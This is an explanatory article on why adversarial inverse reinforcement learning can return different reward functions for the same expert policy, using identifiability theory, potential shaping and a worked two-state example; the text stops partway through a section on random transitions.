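# Why adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can return different reward functions for the same optimal policy

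## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Given recorded behaviour, usually demonstrations by an expert, IRL searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, that would make this behaviour a good choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which uses neural networks to infer the reward. AIRL trains a reward network against a policy, the rule by which a learner picks its actions, until the learner behaves like the expert.

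Running AIRL twice on the same demonstrations with different random seeds can produce similar policies but different rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) reports an example using SC-AIRL, an AIRL variant, and records of 52 human participants. Across three seeds, SC-AIRL's accuracy at predicting the participants' actions differed by no more than 0.005. Yet the rewards from two of those seeds correlated at only 0.798, even though correlation ignores added constants and differences of scale. SC-AIRL's rewards correlated almost as well with those of a different AIRL variant, at 0.784 and 0.764, so changing the seed altered the reward nearly as much as changing the method. Similar accuracy does not prove that the policies were identical, and some variants' accuracy varied more across seeds. Episode-AIRL, for example, scored 0.652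 with one seed and 0.704 with the other two.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) ran AIRL with five seeds because of the method's "high variance" and kept the seed that scored best on the true reward. A user who has only demonstrations can't select a run this way because they don't have the true reward.

### Rewards, policies and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, define one by a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) for the next state s', a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward now, and a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much.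 A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

An agent that maximises only expected discounted reward has no reason to randomise. It typically takes the same action every time it visits a state, and a slight change in the reward can switch that action abruptly. Such an agent is a poor model of people, whose choices vary, and an observer can learn little about its reward from its behaviour. IRL researchers therefore often assume a soft-optimal policy, which is optimal when each step's reward is increased by λ times the entropy of the agent's choice. The entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions.

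Two quantities describe what such an agent can expect. The value V(s) is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards and bonuses that it can obtain from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and behaves optimally afterwards. Each determines the other:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over next states s'

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summing over actions a

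The second equation is a smoothed maximum. As λ shrinks to zero, V(s) approaches the largest of the Q values. The difference A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action, and the soft-optimal policy follows from it directly:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Every action has a nonzero probability, and better actions are more likely. The policy approaches uniform random choice as λ grows and approaches always choosing the best action as λ shrinks. Adding a constant c to every reward raises both V and Q by c/(1 − γ), so the policy doesn't change.

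In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) reasonably question why anyone would care about the entropy of their own decisions, and they offer an economist's reading of the same formula. In this reading, the agent always takes its best action, but each action also carries a small random payoff that the agent can see and the observer cannot. If these hidden payoffs follow the bell-like type 1 extreme value distribution, the choices look random to the observer, in exactly the proportions above. The mathematics of inference is the same in both readings.

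### Why look for a reward

In the simplest form of the IRL problem, the observer knows the expert's policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ, and must infer which reward the expert was maximising. Real observers have only a finite record, but Cao and colleagues point out that simple counting recovers the policy and the transitions if the record is long enough and the expert keeps returning to every state. More data of the same kind does not help the observer infer the reward from the policy.

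An observer who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour does not need to infer a reward. Imitation learning copies the policy, and it does about as well when the task stays the same. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that produces a policy but no usable reward, and found a negligible difference overall. GAIL scored higher with a simulated four-legged "ant" (1,358.7 against 1,238.6), and AIRL scored higher with a simulated "half-cheetah" (1,839.8 against 1,642.8).

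Inferring a reward is useful mainly for circumstances the demonstrations don't cover. A copied policy records responses to the old environment, whereas an agent can optimise a reward again in a new one. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so past behaviour is a weak guide to behaviour under a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that there was little historical evidence about the effects of a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide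 emissions.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper gave IRL its modern form, also hoped to model human and animal learning, and argued that a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. IRL also helps with tasks for which nobody can write the reward down, such as scrambling an egg. In chess, by contrast, the rules define the reward (win, lose or draw). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

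A route recommender covers much the same roads as the recorded trips, so a reward that reproduces good routes may be enough, even if it doesn't match what drivers care about. A forecast about an untried tax depends far more on having the right reward.

### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

Control engineers studied this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy, asked which "criterion function or functions" lead to it, and solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index corresponds to a reward, though it is usually minimised. Kalman's complete analysis covered only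 problems with a linear system with constant coefficients, a linear control law acting through a single variable, measurable states and quadratic losses.

Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a NASA report on human operators, explained why such limits are needed. An analyst who is free to choose any loss function can find one that makes any given control system optimal, even an unstable one. They also warned that a quadratic loss may not be the only one that fits. Sherman had shown in 1958 that, for Gaussian signals, the predictor with the smallest mean square error is also the best under any other symmetric measure that grows with the size of the error. Someone observing that predictor could not tell which of these measures its designer had used.

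By 1998, Russell had observed that data on states and actions do not determine the reward. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal in an MDP, and called the size of that set "degeneracy". To address this, they used linear programming to choose a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. This is a sensible way to pick one reward from many, but it gives no evidence that the expert had that reward.

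The constant reward is the simplest case of degeneracy. If every action in every state gives the same reward, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can therefore rule out a constant reward. An agent with this reward is indifferent between policies, so it may behave exactly like an agent with a goal.

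According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), a linear-programming solver may return a constant reward in practice if its only constraints come from the demonstrations, depending on the objective or how it breaks ties. The paper proposes penalising rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, and preferring rewards under which the demonstrators beat a poor baseline, such as random action, by the widest margin.

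Soft-optimality removes part of the ambiguity in inferring a reward from behaviour. Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought the principle of maximum entropy to IRL in 2008. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits their method with producing a single stochastic policy from the demonstrations and providing a way to reason about experts who are only noisily optimal. According to Fu and colleagues, many policies can explain a set of demonstrations and many rewards can explain a policy, and maximum entropy addresses only the first ambiguity.

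### Training a reward against a policy

AIRL uses the training scheme of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations while another learns to tell them from real examples, but in AIRL the learner's policy produces the imitations. In each round, the learner acts in the environment, and a classifier trains on the learner's and the expert's records to estimate the probability D that each step came from the expert. The learner then adjusts its policy, by any standard reinforcement learning method, to increase its training reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is high for steps that look like the expert's and low for steps that look like the learner's own. As the imitation improves, the two sets of records become harder to tell apart, until ideally they match and D equals ½ everywhere. The scheme needs only samples of behaviour, with no formula for the transition probabilities,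 and it avoids solving the whole MDP again for every candidate reward. An output of ½ everywhere would be useless as a reward, which is why GAIL yields no reward function. AIRL builds a reward network into the classifier, so a reward function remains when training stops.

### A two-state example

An MDP small enough to solve by hand shows the ambiguity. It has two states, L and R. From either state, the action "left" always leads to L and the action "right" always leads to R. The true reward is 0 for a step that begins in L and 1 for a step that begins in R, whichever action the agent takes. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

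Since a button affects only the next state, Q(s, left) = r(s) + 0.9 V(L) and Q(s, right) = r(s) + 0.9 V(R). Putting these into the equation for V gives

V(s) = r(s) + log(exp(0.9 V(L)) + exp(0.9 V(R))).

The logarithm is the same for both states, so V(R) − V(L) = r(R) − r(L) = 1. Substituting V(L) + 1 for V(R) in the equation for L, where the reward is 0, leaves one unknown:

V(L) = 0.9 V(L) + log(1 + exp(0.9))

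Hence 0.1 V(L) = log(3.460) = 1.241, which gives V(L) = 12.41 and V(R) = 13.41. The rest follows.

| State | Button | Next state | Q | Advantage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | left | L | 11.17 | −1.24 | 0.289 |
| L | right | R | 12.07 | −0.34 | 0.711 |
| R | left | L | 12.17 | −1.24 | 0.289 |
| R | right | R | 13.07 | −0.34 | 0.711 |

The expert presses "right" with probability 0.711 in both states. The values include an entropy bonus, so they exceed the 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in reward that an agent would collect by staying in R for ever. The value of L is 12.41, of which 6.40 is expected reward and 6.01 is bonus. With λ close to zero, the bonus would vanish, the expert would press "right" almost every time, and the values would fall to about 9 in L and 10 in R.

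The expert's occasional presses of "left" help an observer infer the reward. If the expert only ever pressed "right" and might be maximising reward alone, the observer could not rule out a constant reward. A soft-optimal expert with a constant reward would press each button half the time, so the observer can rule out a constant reward when the expert presses "right" with probability 0.711. The observer can also calculate from the odds that Q is log(0.711/0.289) = 0.9 higher for "right" than for "left" in each state.

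That number does not determine the reward. The true reward depends only on the state, but a reward that depends only on the button can produce the same policy. Suppose pressing "right" pays 0.9 and pressing "left" pays 0, in either state. V is then 12.41 in both states, and Q is again 0.9 higher for "right", so the soft-optimal policy still presses "right" with probability 0.711. Infinitely many other rewards also lead to this policy.

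## Working out which rewards fit one expert

A single formula produces every reward that leads to a given soft-optimal policy. Suppose an observer knows the expert's policy π, the transition probabilities, γ and λ, and picks any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues proved that exactly one reward then has v as its value function and π as its soft-optimal policy:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s), summing over next states s'

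The only condition on π is that every action has a positive probability. The first term comes from the expert's behaviour, while the other two depend on the observer's choice of v. Different choices of v give different rewards for the same policy.

This freedom exists because a policy shows only how the actions in a state compare. In the two-state example, the odds revealed the gap between the two Q values, but raising both by 100 would leave the odds unchanged, so the observer can't tell how good the state is. Without the values of the states, the observer also can't separate the immediate reward in Q from the reward expected later. Knowing every Q value would remove this problem, because *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) showed that the Q values determine the average reward of every action in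 every state.

### Why every choice of v works

Every reward that fits must have this form. If π is soft-optimal for a reward r with value function V, then

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

Solving for r gives the formula, with V in the place of v.

It remains to show that an arbitrary v really is the value function of the reward built from it. Cao and colleagues substitute f into the equation for V and track the gap g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. After some cancelling, the equation becomes

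exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ T(s'|s,a) g(s')), with the outer sum over actions.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of exponentials, and none of the exponents is larger than γ times the largest gap. So in the state where the gap is largest, max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is below 1, the largest gap can't be positive. By the same argument, the smallest gap can't be negative. The gap is therefore zero in every state, so V equals v and the policy formula gives back π.

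### Counting the freedom

With n states and k actions, a state-action reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives k probabilities in each state, but these must add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent. That leaves n free numbers in the reward, which Cao and colleagues identify with the n values of v. For example, a grid world with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 reward values, but a perfectly known policy gives only 300 equations for them.

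Adding c to v in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, so one of the n free numbers only shifts all rewards by the same amount. The other n − 1 change how the reward varies across states and actions.

The two-state example has four reward values. The policy puts two constraints on them, which leaves two numbers, v(L) and v(R), free to choose. In both states, the expert's log probabilities are −0.341 for "right" and −1.241 for "left". Each row of this table shows the rewards the formula gives for a different v.

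| v(L) | v(R) | L, "left" | L, "right" | R, "left" | R, "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.41 | 12.41 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.241 | −0.341 | −1.241 | −0.341 |
| 0 | 5 | −1.241 | −4.841 | 3.759 | 0.159 |

The first row is the true reward, and the second is the alternative that depends only on the button. The third row, with v = 0, is the logarithm of the policy and equals the second row minus 1.241. When v = 0, every state has the same value, so the agent can ignore the future and respond only to immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

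The fourth row produces the same behaviour as the true reward, even though the reward is now 3.759 for leaving R, the highest for any step, and −4.841 for moving from L to R. In R, Q is 3.759 for "left" and 0.159 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.659 for "right". The gap is still 0.9, so the agent still presses "right" with probability 0.711. Leaving R is less attractive than it looks because the agent can't collect that reward again without first taking the penalty for returning. Starting in L, a trip to R and back yields −4.841 + 0.9 × 3.759 = −1.458, while two steps spent in L yield −2.358. The trip is better by 0.9, exactly as it is under the true reward.

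Correlation doesn't reliably show whether two such rewards fit the same expert. Across the four state-action pairs, the correlation is zero between the true reward and the button reward, and −0.58 between the button reward and the reward in the fourth row.

### Potential shaping

Any two rows of the table differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. Subtracting one row's formula from another's shows that Φ is the difference between their value functions. Between the first row and the fourth, Φ(L) = 12.41 − 0 = 12.41 and Φ(R) = 13.41 − 5 = 8.41. The reward for a step from L to R therefore changes by 0.9 × 8.41 − 12.41 = −4.84, as in the table.

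Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged because its terms cancel along any path. Each step adds an amount for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts an amount for starting there. Discounting makes the two amounts equal. The only term left is −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers V and every Q in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantages don't change. This holds with or without an entropy bonus.

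Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of an ordinary reward-maximising agent under every transition rule. Cao and colleagues showed a converse for soft-optimal agents. When the transition rule is known and the reward depends on state and action, any two rewards that fit the same expert differ only by shaping. The converse is false for a strictly optimal expert, because many other changes to the reward also preserve the policy.

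Rewards that differ by shaping also give the same difference in value between one policy and another. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove this for any two policies with the same starting states, transition probabilities and discount factor. In the example, an agent that starts in L earns 9 under the true reward if it always presses "right" and 0 if it always presses "left". Under the reward in the fourth row, it earns −3.41 and −12.41. The difference is 9 in both cases, and it is also 9 under the other two rows.

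An analyst can therefore use the logarithm of the policy in place of the unknown reward when comparing policies. Van der Laan and colleagues apply this to an agent that loses some of its options, such as a user whose platform withdraws a product. The log-policy correctly predicts the agent's new policy and the change in value, provided that the remaining actions have the same effects as before. If the transition probabilities or discount factor change, rewards that fit the same expert generally give different predictions.

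### The same result in econometrics

Economists reached this characterisation first, for dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, payoffs hidden from the observer take the place of the entropy bonus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only source of ambiguity in these models, 19 years before Cao and colleagues' theorem.

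The economists' usual remedy is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, typically at zero. Kang shows how the rest follows. With λ = 1, setting f(s,a) = 0 for the anchor action in the formula gives

v(s) = −log π(a|s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

Each state has one such equation, and the system has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The formula then gives the reward of every other action. With "left" as the anchor in the two-state example, v(L) = 1.241 + 0.9 v(L), so v(L) = 12.41, and v(R) is also 12.41. The resulting reward is the button reward. With "right" as the anchor, "left" gets −0.9 in both states.

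Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state. The analyst chooses the weight on each action, and an anchor is the special case where one action gets all the weight. Equal weights and an average of zero would give −0.45 for "left" and 0.45 for "right".

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true in that every policy has a fitting reward with the chosen anchor, but that reward may not be the expert's. In the example, each of these conventions returns a reward that depends only on the button, while the true reward depends only on the state. An anchor recovers the true reward only if the analyst's assumption about the anchor action is correct. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be reasonable for an outside option, such as not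 buying anything.

The same calculation can test whether a candidate reward fits an expert:

1. Choose one action in each state and add the candidate's reward for that action to the right-hand side of the equation above. (If λ is not 1, multiply the logarithm by λ.)
2. Solve for v.
3. Put v into the formula and compare the results with the candidate's rewards for all the other actions.

The true reward passes this test. Using "left" as the chosen action gives v(L) = 12.41 and v(R) = 13.41, and the formula then correctly returns 0 for "right" in L and 1 for "right" in R. Doubling the true reward gives v(R) = 14.41, and the formula returns −0.9 for "right" in L. The doubled reward there is 0, so it doesn't fit when λ = 1.

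With real data, the comparison is only approximate, and it is least reliable for rare actions because the formula uses the logarithm of their probability. If an observer estimates a probability of 0.001 as 0.01, the first term of the formula is too high by 2.3λ. If an action never appears in the data, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is not finite.

### Large and continuous state spaces

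Cao and colleagues prove their theorem for finite sets of states and actions, but researchers often use AIRL on robots whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Recent work shows that much the same ambiguity remains when states are continuous. Van der Laan and colleagues cover general state spaces with a finite set of actions and no final step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow both states and actions to be continuous, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. In continuous state spaces, a free function replaces the free numbers, so the rewards that fit can differ in infinitely many ways.

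In continuous spaces, the reward can also vary in ways it can't in small examples. Two rewards lead to the same distribution of behaviour if they differ only by shaping and by changes confined to situations with zero probability. Where no single state has positive probability, a reward could spike at one state without affecting behaviour.

Restricting the form of the reward can remove some or all of this freedom. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, such as speed and distance from a target. Two sets of weights fit the same expert only if their rewards differ by a shaping term, except in situations that have zero probability. If no combination of the features produces such a term, at most one set of weights fits. The restriction then rules out rewards that the demonstrations can't, so the answer depends on whether the features describe the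 expert's reward.

### What other experts leave undetermined

How much freedom remains in choosing the reward depends on how the expert behaves and how much of that behaviour the observer sees. Skalse and colleagues catalogue the changes to a reward that leave different kinds of evidence unchanged. They use rewards of the form r(s,a,s'), which can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Ng and Russell (2000) used rewards that depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues let them depend on the action as well. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that the broader form exposes structure that both earlier analyses miss.

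The extra structure is next-state redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose that "right" reached R only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise led to L. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for reaching R and −3 for reaching L, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. An agent that maximises expected reward treats the two reward functions identically. Redistribution also allows any reward for impossible steps, such as pressing "left" in the original example and arriving in R. Neither affects behaviour until the transition probabilities change.

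When λ is known, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert differ only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Skalse and colleagues find the same for a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who applies the soft-optimal choice formula to ordinary action values, which include no future entropy bonuses.

A strictly optimal expert leaves much more open. A fitting reward must still have a value function, which Skalse and colleagues write as Ψ, and it must satisfy

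r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Ψ(s') ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Here r(s,a) is the average reward over next states. The soft-optimal expert's policy gave an equation for every action. This one gives only an upper limit for each action that the expert avoids.

In the two-state example, a strictly optimal expert always presses "right". If the rewards for "right" are the true ones, 0 in L and 1 in R, then Ψ is 9 in L and 10 in R, and the reward for "left" can be anything below 0.9 in L and anything below 1.9 in R. The rewards for "right" can vary too, since each choice of Ψ(L) and Ψ(R) gives a different pair. All four rewards can therefore vary independently within limits, whereas the soft-optimal expert left only two free numbers. The soft-optimal expert's mistakes are informative because worse mistakes are rarer, so their frequency shows how much worse each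 action is.

These limits assume that the expert uses every optimal action. An observer who knows this can infer that any action the expert never takes is strictly worse, and so can rule out a constant reward, which would otherwise still fit.

Changing the rewards can change the optimal policy even when their ranking stays the same. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent should wait one step for a reward of 1.2 instead of taking 1 now, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If the larger reward falls to 1.05, the agent should take 1 now, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945.

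Recorded behaviour reveals a policy only in the states that the expert visits. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with some probability, so with enough data the record covers every state the expert can reach, and only rewards in unreachable states are completely unconstrained. A strictly optimal expert may visit only some of the reachable states. If such an expert starts in R and always presses "right", the record never includes L, and the rewards there can take almost any value, as long as the rewards in R still make it optimal to stay there. For example, if staying in L gave a reward of 100 per step, L would have a value of 1,000, and the reward for leaving R would have to be below −890.

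The table summarises which changes each kind of evidence leaves free.

| Evidence | Potential shaping | Next-state redistribution | Positive scaling | Lower reward for a non-optimal action | Any reward in unreachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal policy in every state, λ known | Free | Free | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Unlimited records of a soft-optimal expert, λ known | Free | Free | Fixed | Fixed | Free |
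| Strictly optimal policy in every state | Free | Free | Free | Free | Fixed |
| Unlimited records of a strictly optimal expert | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |

### Scale and other assumptions

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which actions are best, so a strictly optimal expert gives no information about the reward's scale. With a soft-optimal expert, the observer can learn the scale only relative to λ, because the action frequencies depend on the ratio of the reward to λ. In the two-state example, doubling the true reward while keeping λ at 1 would raise the probability of pressing "right" from 0.711 to 0.858. Doubling λ as well would bring it back to 0.711.

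The scale of an inferred reward therefore depends on the λ that the analyst assumes. In the formula, doubling both λ and v doubles f, so an analyst who assumes λ = 2 gets exactly the rewards that fit with λ = 1, each multiplied by two. Van der Laan and colleagues set λ to 1 for this reason and express all rewards in the resulting units. If two learned rewards differ by a constant factor, the only cause may be that the analyses assumed different entropy weights. If both analyses used the same λ and fit the expert exactly, their rewards cannot differ only in scale, unless the reward is equivalent to a constant and the expert chooses at random.

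The inferred reward also depends on the assumed discount factor, and changing that factor can do more than rescale the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or data. In the example, an analyst who assumes γ = 0.5 and looks for a reward that depends only on the state will conclude that the reward in R is 1.8 higher than in L, when the true difference is 1. The analyst gives less weight to the future, so the reward in R must be larger to explain the same preference for going there.

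A good fit can't show that these assumptions are right. The formula works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so every such policy is soft-optimal for some reward, whatever λ and γ the analyst assumes. Someone who presses "right" 71 per cent of the time out of habit will appear to be pursuing a goal. Skalse and Abate stress that the usual models of behaviour are too simple for people, who are often averse to risk and tend to discount the future differently from the way γ describes. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them.

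## Reading what AIRL returns

The formula for the rewards that fit an expert leaves the function v open. AIRL users never choose v explicitly. AIRL trains two networks, a reward term g and a shaping term h, and h takes the place of v. Whether two runs return the same g depends on whether training fixes h.

### One round of training

Fu and colleagues combine the two networks into a score for each step from state s to state s' by action a:

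f(s,a,s') = g + γh(s') − h(s)

From here on, f means this score and not the general fitting reward of the previous section. The user decides whether g depends on the state alone or on the state and the action. The classifier turns the score into a probability that the step came from the expert:

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's current policy. The learner can compute π(a|s) directly, so the classifier only has to learn g and h.

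In each round, training adjusts g and h to reduce the classifier's loss, which is the average of −log D over the expert's steps plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the learner's steps. The learner then updates its policy to increase its training reward, log D − log(1 − D).

The training reward has a simpler form. Since 1 − D = π/(exp(f) + π), the ratio D/(1 − D) is exp(f)/π, and therefore

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s).

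The average of −log π over the learner's own actions is the entropy of its policy, so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1. If the expert's λ has another value, AIRL infers the expert's reward divided by that value.

Kang derives the classifier from the probabilities of whole trajectories. The derivation assumes that the probability of an expert trajectory is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total score. The probability of a learner trajectory is the product of the same transition probabilities and the learner's action probabilities. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the log-odds that a trajectory came from the expert are the sum of f − log π over its steps, plus a constant. AIRL uses one term of this sum to classify one step. This is an approximation, because an exact one-step classifier would also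 have to account for all the histories that could lead to the step.

An earlier method, GAN-GCL, classifies whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that its classifier overfitted and gave the learner a poor signal. GAN-GCL scored 460.6 on the simulated ant and −670.7 on the half-cheetah, far below AIRL on both.

### The end point

For a fixed learner, it is easy to find the best possible classifier. If a particular step makes up a share ρ_E of the expert's record and ρ_π of the learner's, it contributes −ρ_E log D − ρ_π log(1 − D) to the loss. This is smallest when D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the two shares are equal and D is ½ for every step. Then exp(f) equals π, and π equals the expert's policy π_E, so

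f(s,a,s') = log π_E(a|s) = A(s,a).

The second equality is the formula for the soft-optimal policy with λ = 1.

In the two-state example, f ends at −0.341 for "right" and −1.241 for "left" in both states. Suppose f already has these values but the learner still presses each button half the time. The training reward is then −0.341 − log 0.5 = 0.352 for "right" and −0.548 for "left", so the learner starts pressing "right" more often. When it presses "right" with the expert's probability of 0.711, both training rewards are zero.

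Many rewards fit the expert, and the end point fixes f to one of them, the logarithm of the policy, for every step the expert takes. The formula gives this reward for v = 0. Kang points out that f contains no new information there, since an observer could get the same numbers by counting how often the expert takes each action. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it scores each action by what the optimal policy does in the training environment.

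This gives a quick test for a finished run with a finite set of actions. At the end point, the values of exp(f) for the actions in each state must add up to 1, as 0.711 and 0.289 do in the example. If the sum is far from 1, f is not yet the logarithm of any policy. A sum of 1 does not prove that the run succeeded, because f could be the logarithm of the wrong policy.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that AIRL is not generally guaranteed to reach the global optimum, and that f need not be an advantage function at any time during training.

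### How g can change while f stays the same

The loss and the training reward depend on g and h only through f. Suppose that one run ends with networks g and h. Take any function Φ of the state, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to g, and subtract Φ from h. The new score is

g + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(h(s') − Φ(s')) − (h(s) − Φ(s)) = g + γh(s') − h(s).

Every Φ cancels, so both pairs of networks give the same classifier probabilities, the same loss and the same training reward for the learner. More data therefore cannot distinguish between them.

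A state-action g can make this exchange whenever transitions are deterministic. The state and action then determine s', so γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is itself a function of the state and action. Kang shows that, for any bounded h, there is a state-action g that reaches the end point:

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s)

This is the formula from the previous section, with λ = 1 and h in the place of v. The four rewards in that section's table are therefore four possible results of running AIRL on the two-state example. If one run ends with h equal to the true values, 12.41 in L and 13.41 in R, its g is the true reward. If another ends with h equal to 0 in L and 5 in R, its g is the odd-looking reward that pays 3.759 for leaving R. For a step from L to R, the scores are

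0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.341

−4.841 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = −0.341.

The scores also agree for the other three steps. These two runs would have the same policy and the same classifier, but a plot of g would make them look like models of two different experts.

The shaping term can absorb the shaping, but nothing forces it to when g depends on both state and action. The g that a run returns then depends on how the networks were initialized and trained, which the next section covers.

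Some users leave out h. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses a single network f(s,a), on the grounds that the state-only form requires the actual next state, which many offline or partially observed problems do not provide. Without h, the reward network has no second network to exchange terms with. Two runs that reach the optimum must therefore return the same reward, but that reward is the logarithm of the expert's policy.

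### What a state-only g recovers

Fu and colleagues' main theoretical result concerns a g that depends only on the state. Such a g can't absorb γΦ(s') − Φ(s) unless that expression is the same for every action in a state. Under the assumptions below, only a constant Φ meets this requirement, and AIRL recovers the true reward r and its value function V up to constants. Kang's version of the theorem shows how the constants are related:

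h(s) = V(s) + c

g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c

The theorem assumes that:

- the true reward depends only on the state
- g and h also depend only on the state
- each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and γ is above zero
- the environment connects its states closely enough, a condition that a later section explains
- training has reached the exact end point for every possible transition.

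The proof compares the learned score with the true advantage, which is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) when transitions are deterministic. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(g(s) − h(s)) − (r(s) − V(s)) = γ(V(s') − h(s')).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the next state, so the difference between V and h must be the same for all states the agent can reach from s in one step. If the environment links enough states in this way, the difference is the same in all states.

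In the two-state example, two comparisons are enough to recover the difference in reward. The score is −0.341 for a step from L to R and −1.241 for a step from L to L. These scores differ by 0.9(h(R) − h(L)), so h must be 1 higher in R. The score for a step from R to R is also −0.341, so g(R) − h(R) = g(L) − h(L), and g must also be 1 higher in R, which is the true difference in reward.

Two successful state-only runs can still return g and h that differ by constants. One run might end with h equal to 12.41 and 13.41 and g equal to 0 and 1, while another ends with h equal to 0 and 1 and g equal to −1.241 and −0.241. As a check, the difference in g should be 1 − γ times the difference in h. If h differs by 12.41 and γ = 0.9, g should differ by 1.241. If h differs by 100 and γ = 0.99, g should differ by 1.

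A perfect fit doesn't confirm the first assumption, because state-only AIRL would fit an expert with the button reward equally well and return a reward for being in R that this expert does not have.

### Random transitions

When transitions are random, AIRL may not be able to make the score equal the expert's log-probability, log π_E(a|s), because the score depends on the next state through γh(s') and the log-probability does not.

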